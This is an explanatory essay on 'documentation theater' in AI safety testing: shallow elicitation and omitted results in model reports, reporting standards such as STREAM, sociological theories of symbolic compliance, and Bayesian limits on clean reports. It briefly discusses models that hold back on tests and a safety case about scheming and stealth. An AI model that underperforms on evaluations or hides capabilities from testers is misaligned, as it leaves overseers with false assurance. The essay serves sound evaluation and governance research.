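# Documentation theater in process-based AI assessment standards

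## What process-based standards ask for and how they can be met on paper

Documentation theater occurs when an organization meets every reporting and procedural requirement for safety testing on paper, but the testing is weak or the documents leave out unfavorable results. The phrase is not an established technical term. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises with process-based standards, which prescribe how developers conduct and report an assessment but let them choose the tests. AI companies use these tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the public learns about the tests mostly from documents the companies write.

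Suppose a company is about to release a language model and publishes a report on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The report names the threat, a novice with some science training, and describes the test, 200 questions on fixing failed laboratory procedures. It gives the author of the answer key, the exact model version, the prompt and the number of attempts per question, which was one. The model scored 41 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 to 48. Professional biologists scored 58 percent on the same questions, so the company concludes that the model is below its danger threshold. This report could satisfy every item on a reviewer's checklist. But the company never gave the model a second attempt or a search tool. The model also beat the biologists on a different test, about obtaining materials, which the company classed as unfinished and left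 out of the report.

### Scores, thresholds and reports

The company in the example ran a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Many such evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

How well a model scores depends partly on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools such as web search, repeated attempts, a larger computing budget, or fine-tuning (further training on relevant examples). *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single technique of this sort can raise a model's benchmark results to the level of a significantly larger model. With repetition alone, a model that gets a question right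 one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. Someone trying to misuse the model can make those ten attempts, but benefits from the full 65 percent only if they can recognize the right answer.

A safety decision depends on the highest score that a determined user could get from the model. Luck and faulty tests aside, a measured score cannot exceed that maximum, so it is a lower bound on ability. A high score can therefore show that a capability is present, but a low score shows that it is absent only if the testers came close to the maximum. Falling well short of it is called under-elicitation, and a confidence interval does not reveal it. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), by Canada's AI Safety Institute and published by ISED, the federal industry department, the interval describes how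 a score would vary over similar questions. It does not show how much the score would rise with a better prompt.

A test score is not always a lower bound on a model's capability, because the answers may have been in its training data or it may have exploited a loophole in the scoring. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a benchmark can as easily overstate as understate what a model does in the real world. For dangerous capabilities, though, understatement is the error that can lead a developer to release a risky model.

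Developers publish their results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which covers a model's testing and risks. Its conclusions usually refer to a safety framework: the developer's published rules for testing its models and for what it does when they reach a danger threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, but only seven include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. (California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to publish a framework.)

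Companies usually want their models to score high on benchmarks, but thresholds give them a reason to want low scores on dangerous capability evaluations. A score below the threshold spares the company extra safeguards and perhaps a delay, and half-hearted testing produces low scores.

### Why standardize the procedure and not the tests

A regulator could avoid some of this by naming the tests and the pass mark. The main objection is that tests become less useful over time. Kapoor and colleagues point to five popular benchmarks, including the software test SWE-Bench, that have had successors within the past two years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), any fixed test eventually fails because scores rise until they no longer separate one model from another, test questions leak into training data, and developers optimize for whatever the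 test measures. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) reports that some outdated tests persist simply because influential models were once evaluated on them, and that AI companies have little incentive to drop a benchmark that makes their models look good. A test required by law would presumably be even harder to retire.

Developers and their products also differ too much for one list of tests. This is the main argument of Coglianese and Crum (2025) in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They accept that an AI-assisted car brake could take a standard braking test because its job is narrow. But a general-purpose model has no single job, and they consider uniform performance tests for AI as a whole unrealistic. The safety frameworks support their argument to some extent. Cohere's deals with malware and discriminatory outputs, while Google DeepMind's has thresholds for weapons, harmful manipulation and misaligned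 models.

Management-based regulation directs firms to plan toward a public goal and lets them choose the means. Coglianese and Lazer studied it in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Official work on AI testing has moved in a similar direction. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has drafted a framework that gives organizations a structured way to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

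Coglianese and Crum write that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and produce the required analyses only pro forma, so they want some form of auditing. Auditing may not fully solve this problem, because the regulator knows less about the product than the firm does. That gap in knowledge is the reason for flexible rules, but it also makes it hard for the regulator to judge whether the firm's plan or test was any good. A fixed test is crude, but a developer cannot swap it for an easier one. However, the Canadian institute warns in ISED's post that overly rigid approaches to evaluation reporting also risk encouraging gaming.

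### A reporting standard and a procedural standard

McCaslin and seven colleagues proposed STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) in August 2025. They refined it with feedback from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its first version deals with benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups.

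| Group | Criteria | What the developer discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat at issue, scores that would rule the capability in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, who or what did the grading |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
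| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human participants did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, evidence that would have overturned them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

Several criteria are alternatives, so no evaluation is subject to all 28. A report earns half a point for the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for more detail. A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applies the checklist to recent model reports.

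McCaslin and colleagues limit the standard's scope to the quality of reporting. They write that a model report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", provided that outside reviewers get the information they need to see the flaws. To prevent superficial compliance, they replaced vague prompts with concrete ones. For instance, instead of asking how the developer built the test, they favored asking about the item writers' experience and any independent review of the answer key. Concrete questions are harder to answer with empty words, but a developer can still comply by truthfully describing a weak test.

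The scoring rules require developers to state the number of test runs but set no minimum. Developers can skip ablations, which are reruns under changed conditions such as weaker safeguards or different tools, and still earn the full point by explaining why. They must disclose whether they set their thresholds before or after seeing the results, and either answer is accepted. They must also disclose whether they registered a falsification condition beforehand, meaning a statement of which results would have led to the opposite conclusion, but they are not required to have done so.

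An ablation can change the conclusion drawn from a test, as the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues provide for developers shows. An invented model scores 47.3 percent under standard conditions and 63.7 percent with extra scaffolding (software that organizes the model's steps and tools), a higher computing limit and the best of five attempts. A separate example in the paper uses a threshold of 60 percent, below which a score would count as strong evidence that a capability is absent. If that threshold were applied to the invented model, the standard score would count as such evidence and the higher score would not. Yet a developer that ran only the standard test and gave its reasons would lose no credit on the criterion for ablations.

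Graders are even less likely to catch omitted results. They apply the criteria only to the evaluations in the report, so the company in the invented case loses no points for leaving out its second test. One criterion does require a description of other important evidence, but the company decides what is important. None of this contradicts the purpose of the standard, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The risk is that readers will take a high score as a sign of good testing.

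A procedural standard goes further and tells evaluators how to do the work. A recent example is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes and agencies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* gives guidance on automated tests of language models, in which software scores each answer. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates the guidance to 24 July 2026, and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents it as the network's first. The guidance builds on a NIST draft of preliminary practices for benchmark testing.

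The network's guidance on elicitation is fairly specific. It treats elicitation as a series of experiments in which evaluators adjust prompts and settings, recording each change, the reason for it and its effect. It asks them to divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. In a test of 200 questions, 40 to 60 would therefore determine the final score. The separation guards against overfitting, in which evaluators tune a prompt on the same questions used for the final score. The network also asks evaluators to run several trials per question, record the settings they discarded, and report the model's reasoning effort, meaning how much it works through a question before answering. They should also document whether safeguards were on, since a model that refuses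 to answer can score low on things it knows.

A team that followed all this in good faith would avoid the worst problems in the invented case. But the network sets no minimum number of trials and tells evaluators to balance trials against budget. Under its definition, elicitation need not aim for the upper limit of what a model can do; the right level depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators are told to keep records of discarded settings but need not publish them. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, not developers testing their own models, and it does not cover interpreting results, attempts to break safeguards, or tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools. An evaluator could try three settings, run two trials, log everything neatly and still satisfy much of the guidance.

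### Where documentation theater begins and ends

Documentation theater takes two forms, and a document can be complete despite either. One is shallow elicitation, in which the developer does the required kind of testing but with too little effort to support the conclusion it draws. The other is omitting unfavorable results that bear on that conclusion. Documentation theater is a kind of safetywashing, a broader term for any appearance of safety without matching substance. In documentation theater, the appearance comes from complying with a testing or reporting standard. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) applies the term safetywashing to organizations that disclose information or satisfy formal metrics without meaningfully improving safety.

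Documentation theater differs from fraud in that every sentence of the report can be true. Volkswagen committed fraud when it manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, a case McCaslin and colleagues cite, and a developer that invented a score would be doing the same. Omissions are harder to separate from fraud. McCaslin and colleagues also cite the drug company Merck, which purposely obscured worrying heart data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Roughly, an omission becomes fraud when the company also states that no such result exists, or hides the result in breach of a duty to disclose it.

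Honest error is harder to distinguish from documentation theater, because capable teams under-elicit by accident. The International Network lists some of the causes, including a provider serving the model in a degraded state, a wrong formatting template, and a model that misreads the instructions or refuses so subtly that nobody notices. A team that put in the effort its conclusion required and still got a misleadingly low score made a mistake. A team that stopped once it had filled in the form engaged in documentation theater, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. A release date can also lead a team to stop early, and McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluators working under intense time pressure. The difference depends on the team's effort and what it had reason to know, and reasonable people will disagree about particular cases.

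Some omissions from an evaluation report are legitimate. In ISED's post, the Canadian institute advises evaluators to withhold datasets on weapons, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of their test questions to keep them out of future training data. In place of a hazardous dataset, they should describe how they made and validated it, perhaps with harmless synthetic examples. STREAM lets a developer omit hazardous details without penalty if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party signs an attestation that it has seen the details and finds them adequate.

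A reader who has only the document often cannot tell these situations apart. "One attempt per question" may come from a team that was short of money, one that had read the transcripts and had good reason to think more attempts would not help, or one that preferred not to find out whether they would. A redaction looks the same whether it hides the name of a pathogen or a bad score. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders find it difficult to verify full elicitation, and ask for detailed descriptions partly for that reason. They also make some requirements binding only "when applicable" and leave the developer to notice when they apply. They expect that outsiders will often be unable to see poor compliance with these requirements, so it may not affect the score.

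## Theories of ritual verification and symbolic compliance

Schools, hospitals and company accounts have long been hard to judge from their documents. Since the 1970s, sociologists and accounting scholars have tried to explain why organizations produce careful paperwork that has little effect on the work it describes. Most of their research predates current AI, so applying it to AI testing takes some interpretation.

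### Adopting structures for legitimacy

Much of this research builds on *Institutionalized Organizations* by Meyer and Rowan (1977), a theoretical paper about formal structure, which is an organization's departments, positions, programs and stated policies. Researchers kept finding that formal structure was only loosely connected to daily work. People often broke the rules, and some evaluation systems were too vague to coordinate much. These findings challenged the conventional view that organizations build formal structures because they coordinate complicated work efficiently.

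Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt structures partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. A company with a safety department looks responsible whether or not the department prevents accidents. Looking responsible helps it attract loans and investment, and using accepted techniques helps it avoid claims of negligence.

They expected this to matter most where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a lawsuit can discredit a bad one. A high school graduate is harder to discredit, so schools depend more on certified teachers and approved courses. Dangerous capability testing is more like schooling, because its product is often a judgment that a model cannot do something, which an outsider cannot confirm from a low score.

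Organizations that depend on formal structures for support often find that the general rules fit particular cases badly and that following them costs money. An organization could refuse to follow the rules, but it would lose support. It could promise reform, but that would amount to admitting that its present arrangements are inadequate. According to Meyer and Rowan, organizations usually respond by decoupling, which means they keep the formal structure, let the actual work vary, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Instead of inspecting the work, people inside and outside the organization follow a "logic of confidence and good faith", assuming that everyone is doing their job and overlooking signs to the contrary.

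At an AI company, a release committee might receive a four-page summary of the biology tests and never ask for the transcripts. The committee trusts the evaluators, who assume the committee would have asked if it wanted more. As a result, nobody has checked whether the tests were any good, even though nobody has lied.

Meyer and Rowan supported their argument with examples and other people's research, not data of their own. They expected organizations in one industry to look alike on paper while differing in practice. METR's finding that twelve AI safety frameworks share common elements fits that expectation, but it could also mean that the industry has converged on good practice.

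### Michael Power's audit society

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, turned from the organizations to the people who check them. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999; first published 1997) tried to explain why auditing had grown so much in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, with medical, teaching, environmental and many other audits added to financial ones. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability and control.

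His argument has four steps. He had set out most of them in a 1994 paper, which Maltby (2007) goes through in detail in *There is no such thing as audit society*.

1. Demand for accountability creates demand for checking. Investors cannot watch managers themselves, so a third party vouches for the accounts. Governments extended this model to public services when they gave local bodies more independence but still wanted central control.
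2. Auditors increasingly examine an organization's own system of controls instead of the work itself.
3. Organizations reshape themselves to be auditable. They set up records, procedures and reporting lines that an auditor can follow, whether or not these help with the work.
4. The fact that an audit took place produces comfort. Power wrote that "submission to audit establishes legitimacy regardless of the operational substance of audit".

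The public usually expects more from an audit than it delivers, for example that it will reliably detect fraud. Power thought this gap suited both auditors, who could charge fees in line with the high expectations, and regulators, who could appear to be in control. Similarly, according to a summary of Power's research by REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, value-for-money audits were presented as examining outcomes but tended to look at measurable outputs and cost-efficiency.

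The same thing could happen with a process-based standard for AI. A regulator that cannot test every model would ask whether the developer has a sound testing procedure. The developer would hire people to document one, and the public would hear that the developer complied with the standard.

Power described two ways in which auditing fails, one of which is decoupling, where the audit leaves practice unchanged. One sign of decoupling, quoted in *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), is that an organization creates special units "explicitly to manage the external audit process". An AI company, for example, might set up a reporting team that gathers test results after executives have fixed the release date. The team might write an excellent model report while the people who train and release models work as they did before.

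In colonization, the audit changes practice for the worse. Suppose a company's biologists used to spend weeks questioning each new model, checking whether it gave help that a novice could use. This work has no fixed set of questions, answer key or confidence interval, so it earns little credit under a reporting standard designed for benchmarks. The company reassigns the biologists to writing multiple-choice questions, and its reports improve, but it knows less about its models.

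Closer scrutiny of testing should help if the audit has left the testing unchanged, but if the audit distorts testing, more of the same scrutiny will make the problem worse.

In an article for The Independent launching his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, Power wrote that businesses and public bodies tend strongly toward fraud and waste without strict external oversight. But he objected that Britain had extended a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability.

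### Policies that people carry out without serving the goal

Decoupling usually meant a gap between policy and practice, where an organization says one thing and does another. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that this usage hides a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, where people carry out a policy but it does little for its goal. Organizations are under growing pressure to follow their policies and to have policies on more subjects. Bromley and Powell expect that when organizations monitor activities whose effects are unclear, internal structures will become more complex, reform will become permanent, and resources will drift away from core goals.

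Bromley and colleagues studied strategic planning in a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They interviewed the leaders and found that 93 of the charities had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some of these charities had adopted planning without meaningfully carrying it out, because they lacked the will or the capacity. Others had made planning routine, but their plans were only weakly connected to the charity's purpose. The evidence comes mainly from the leaders' own accounts, since the researchers obtained copies of few plans. Still, the study suggests that an empty plan need not involve bad faith, because some charities lacked the skills to use one.

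The means–ends gap is the more troublesome one for AI testing. A developer's safety framework might promise to give every new model a 200-question biology test, with three attempts per question and an answer key checked by an outside expert. If staff do exactly this and publish everything, an auditor who compares the plan with the test logs will find nothing wrong. But the questions might come from undergraduate textbooks, while the threat in the framework is a model that can coach a novice through weeks of failed laboratory work. If harmless and dangerous models are equally likely to score between 85 and 90 percent on such a test, a score in that range gives a reader no reason to change their estimate of the danger.

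Shallow elicitation is often a means–ends gap too, because one attempt satisfies a standard that sets no minimum. Omitting a result can be either a means–ends gap or a gap between policy and practice. It departs from policy if the company's framework promises to publish all results, but it may break no rule if the framework promises only "important" ones.

Closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between practice and results. A regulator who suspects that companies ignore their own policies will want uniform rules that are easy to check. Such rules work worst when nobody is sure which tests predict real harm. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on corporate social responsibility to shift its focus from whether companies carry out their programs to how those programs affect society and the environment. For AI, the equivalent question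 would be whether a test plan could have identified a dangerous model.

A company's policy and practice can separate without a decision by senior management. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. A single AI company might therefore have a serious cybersecurity testing program and a superficial biology one without anyone having chosen that result.

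### How regulators come to accept the symbols

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, explained how symbolic structures can change the law itself, using American employment discrimination as her main case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that these structures show attention to the law while leaving managers much of their freedom. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended the structures as protection against lawsuits, and they became what a responsible employer was expected to have.

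Judges then began to treat the existence of these structures as evidence that the employer had treated people fairly. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates help to determine what the law requires. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* by analyzing 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to these structures more over the period, and were most likely to do so when plaintiffs had little clout and when they had to rule on features of an organization that they could not observe.

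The last condition describes elicitation well, because a judge or regulator can see that a company has a safety framework, a testing team and a 200-page model report, but not how hard the team tried to elicit the model's capabilities. If Edelman's account carries over to AI, companies' existing habits will become common practice, standards bodies will write that practice down, and courts will accept compliance with the standard as reasonable care. Her evidence comes from employment law, though, and a regulator with technical staff and access to test logs would be harder to satisfy than a judge reading a written policy.

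In Edelman's account, judges mistake the structure of compliance for its substance; they need not want empty compliance. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question the standard assumption that policymakers are sincere when they promote such practices. Power had suggested something similar, writing that regulators benefit from appearing to be in control. Whether policymakers are mistaken or insincere matters because better evidence about testing helps a regulator who has been misled, but does little for a government that mainly wants to be seen regulating.

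### Ethics washing, audit washing and safetywashing

Critics of AI companies took up these ideas under names modeled on "greenwashing", or exaggerating environmental virtue. The first of these names was "ethics washing". In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner worried that companies were substituting ethical commitments for binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term in 2019 to the European Union's AI ethics guidelines, although he had served on the expert group that wrote them.

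Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu extended the argument to algorithmic audits in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), published by the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute. Lawmakers were turning to these audits before anyone had settled what they involved. Goodman and Trehu warned that weak or poorly defined audits could hide problems in a system and give it undeserved credibility. They wanted every audit to specify who conducts it, what it covers, and why and how it is done, including the standard the auditor uses to judge the system. They were more hopeful than Power because they thought clear definitions and standards could make audits reliable. Power's argument implies that organizations would adapt to the new definitions too.

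Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that static standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. They propose a standing board to keep revising the standards so that auditing does not "devolve into safety washing". They also want auditors to examine a company's development process and safety culture, because some defects, such as deliberately corrupted training data, may not be detectable in the finished model.

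Manheim and colleagues want auditors to look at the process as well as the model, whereas Power worried about checks on the system taking the place of checks on the work. They also suggest that developers predict a model's capabilities before training and compare the prediction with the results afterward, which would be hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. A developer can still make vague predictions, but a specific one can turn out wrong in public.

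The word safetywashing was in use by 2022, when Adam Scholl published a post of that title on the forum LessWrong. He compared some AI safety efforts to an oil company that spends little on a butterfly preserve and far more on advertising it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the word a more measurable meaning in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* They collected the scores of dozens of language models on general capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine them into one general capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on that score.

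Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark, and present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues recommended benchmarks that separate safety from general capability.

These results are dated, because they cover models from 2024 or earlier and both models and benchmarks have since changed. The interpretation was also open to objection from the start, since a more capable model may be safer in some respects. For instance, it may make fewer factual mistakes, and a benchmark that records this is not faulty. The finding mainly undermines a developer's claim that special safety work produced a gain when it came from ordinary scaling.

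The correlation means something different for dangerous capability evaluations. Stronger models usually know more about hazardous subjects, so scores on these tests should rise with general capability. This gives outsiders a rough check on elicitation. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at everything else but worse at a biology test, the developer should be able to explain why. The developer may have removed hazardous material from the training data, or left on safeguards that made the model refuse. Otherwise, the testers may not have tried as hard to elicit the capability.

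### Thin evidence and commitments that become real

Maltby criticizes Power's thesis because he declined to define audit, which let him treat financial audits, environmental audits and safety checks as one phenomenon. She also finds him inconsistent because he derives the newer kinds of audit from financial auditing but says that the checklists typical of them are foreign to financial auditors. Her most important objection is that he leaves out the people who would gain from a good audit, such as employees and creditors who need early warning of a company's collapse. Charities and trade unions regularly demand environmental and social audits, and companies regularly resist them. That resistance would be hard to explain if audits only ever gave comfort. She also cites an audit that a company paid for and then disliked, in which Ernst & Young disclosed lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam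 in 1997.

The evidence for the thesis is thinner than its fame suggests. Bruen (2010), in *The System Cannot Fail*, a favorable review of Power's book, calls it valuable but "sometimes lacking empirical support". Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised. The book concentrated on the United Kingdom. It tended to sample on the dependent variable, choosing cases where the effect was already present, so it could not show how common the effect is. It also lacked a theory of how auditing spreads and persists inside organizations. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, adds that the argument may need adjusting for digital technology, as the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blur.

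*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) explains how auditing takes hold through the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone trace a reported figure back to its source. Power argues that people who produce such records every day come to see them as plain facts about performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. They then start keeping similar records in areas where nobody requires them. But Power also concludes that auditing is not inherently harmful, because a value that nobody records can be easy to ignore. For example, if an AI company records how many hours its staff spend on elicitation in each domain, a manager can notice that biology got four hours and coding got four hundred.

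Research on recoupling describes symbolic commitments that later became real. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country that at first adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. The agency hired people with the right background to run the procedure, and some of them believed in it. As they gained influence, the agency began to use the procedure in earnest. An AI company that hires evaluators to fill in reports might also come to take evaluation seriously, since the evaluators know what a good test looks like. They might also leave if the company ignores their advice for long enough.

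Recoupling does not always improve the work. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an elementary school where a new principal enforced accountability rules that had previously had little effect on classrooms. Teachers lost routines they relied on, and the school went through turmoil. Bringing practice closer to policy did not in itself make the policy a good one. Similarly, an AI company that began enforcing the 200-question textbook test would be no better informed about weapons risk.

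### Telling the theories apart

A model report that looks complete is compatible with all of these theories, but they differ in what they predict an investigator with inside access would find.

| Account | What an investigator would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
| Gap between policy and practice | Test logs show fewer attempts, weaker settings or different tests than the framework or report describes |
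| Gap between means and ends | The logs match the report, but the tests cannot separate dangerous models from harmless ones, or a second team gets much higher scores from the same model |
| Colonization | After a reporting standard takes effect, staff abandon useful work that is hard to document |
| Legal endogeneity | Regulators or judges cite the existence of a framework as proof of care without examining the tests |
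| Recoupling | The gaps narrow from one model to the next, and safety staff gain a real say over releases |

Most of this requires internal records from before and after a standard takes effect. Without the earlier records, an investigator could not tell colonization from testing that was always poor. Records from a single point in time would also miss recoupling, because a company that is slowly starting to meet its commitments may look the same as one that never will.

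Comparing risk areas within one company would test Meyer and Rowan's idea that organizations rely more on ceremony when outsiders cannot judge their product. In cybersecurity, a model's attack on a practice system either works or fails, and other researchers can often repeat the test. Biological risk is much harder to check because the decisive experiment would be dangerous or illegal. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the gap between paperwork and real effort should be wider in biology, even under the same management and reporting rules.

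Comparing the effort a company puts into different tests would help show whether weak testing comes from inability or unwillingness. AI companies also publish benchmark scores for marketing, and they want those scores to be as high as possible. A company that gives its model tools, long reasoning time and the best of many attempts on a coding benchmark knows how to elicit strong performance. If it then gives the same model one attempt without tools on a biology test, inexperience is a poor explanation. The company may still have a legitimate reason, such as cost, but it should be able to show evidence for it. Outsiders can make part of this comparison when a company publishes the settings for both tests.

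## Why a complete report can carry little information

Even a complete report gives little reason to think a model is safe if the company would have been almost as likely to publish the same report about a dangerous model. An outsider who has only the finished report can still ask how likely that would have been.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a report should change a reader's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states the rule in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If the claim is that a model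 is dangerous, a report is evidence of safety only to the extent that its ratio is below 1.

### Two tests behind one report

Suppose an outsider thinks a new model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, so the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The developer then publishes a clean report, meaning one that places the model below the danger threshold. A safe model would get a clean report 95 percent of the time and a false alarm the other 5 percent, caused by something like leaked test answers.

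Shallow testing might pass a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.36. The probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 30 percent to about 27 percent, so the outsider has learned almost nothing. If the testing was deep enough to pass a dangerous model only 10 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or 0.11, and the odds fall to 0.045, a probability of about 4 percent.

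Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe, and 665 of the safe ones get clean reports. With shallow testing, 240 of the dangerous models also get clean reports, compared with 30 under deep testing.

Both developers might submit identical reports saying that they tuned the prompt, gave the model a search tool and allowed three attempts per question, even if one spent an afternoon on the prompt and the other spent six weeks. A reviewer with a checklist would give them the same marks, and neither report would include the 80 percent or the 10 percent figure.

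How much the difference between shallow and deep testing matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard rule that a model should be released only if the odds of danger are no higher than 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. In the example, an outsider with no report would accept a release only if L were below about 2.3. A clean report from shallow testing raises that limit to 2.8, and one from deep testing raises it to 22. A regulator who thinks a dangerous release is 100 times worse than a needless delay should not be satisfied with either report, and would need a test that passes a dangerous model only about 2 percent of the time.

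A shallow test is more informative when it raises an alarm. In the example, it flags 20 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 30 to 63 percent. An alarm from a weak test therefore deserves attention, even though the absence of one is only weak evidence of safety.

About thirteen independent clean results from the shallow test would be worth one from the deep test. But the results are independent only if each test gives a new chance to catch a dangerous model, and tests from the same team, with the same prompt and the same missing tools, do not. A model that needed a search tool to show its ability would fail to show it in all thirteen. A report with thirteen such evaluations may therefore be no more informative than a report with one.

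### Finding out how often a test misses

The 80 and 10 percent figures are invented, and a real developer would have to measure them. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. A developer might train a copy of its model on hazardous material until experts agree that the copy can coach a novice, then run the ordinary test on it twenty times, with new testers each time. If the test flagged the copy four times, it would miss about 80 percent of such models. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish how often their tests catch them, and without that figure nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

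A control can also mislead, because the deliberately dangerous copy may be easier to catch than a naturally dangerous model, particularly if the real model recognizes tests and holds back. A high catch rate isn't enough either, because a test that flags nearly everything provides little information. In Kaur's example, a procedure flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones. A result with no flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which would lower a 30 percent probability of danger only to about 22 percent.

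The number of prompts also matters in tests for rare harmful answers. Kaur calculates the chance that a model would give no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. The chance is 0.5 percent for a model that answers harmfully once in 100 prompts, 59 percent for once in 1,000, and 95 percent for once in 10,000. So a result of no harmful answers in 520 prompts is strong evidence against a rate of one in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. Benchmarks also tend to contain many paraphrases of the same request, so the effective number of prompts is smaller than the stated one.

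*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests at the time generally could not rule out a given harmful capability. In terms of the example, too many dangerous models would have passed.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. To do so, DeepMind argued, a model would need both very good stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

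For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that matters for a release, that the model lacked such stealth in real use. Their verdict on situational awareness was the same. They still praised the safety case for being unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its weak points, which shows that a clear and candid document can give a careful reader little evidence for its claims.

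The reviewers declined to put numbers on any of this, writing that probabilities of this kind are highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlap. A more precise ratio would not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise sharpened their thinking but that its output was not directly useful. This suggests that an outsider could not calculate figures like the 27 and 4 percent for an actual model.

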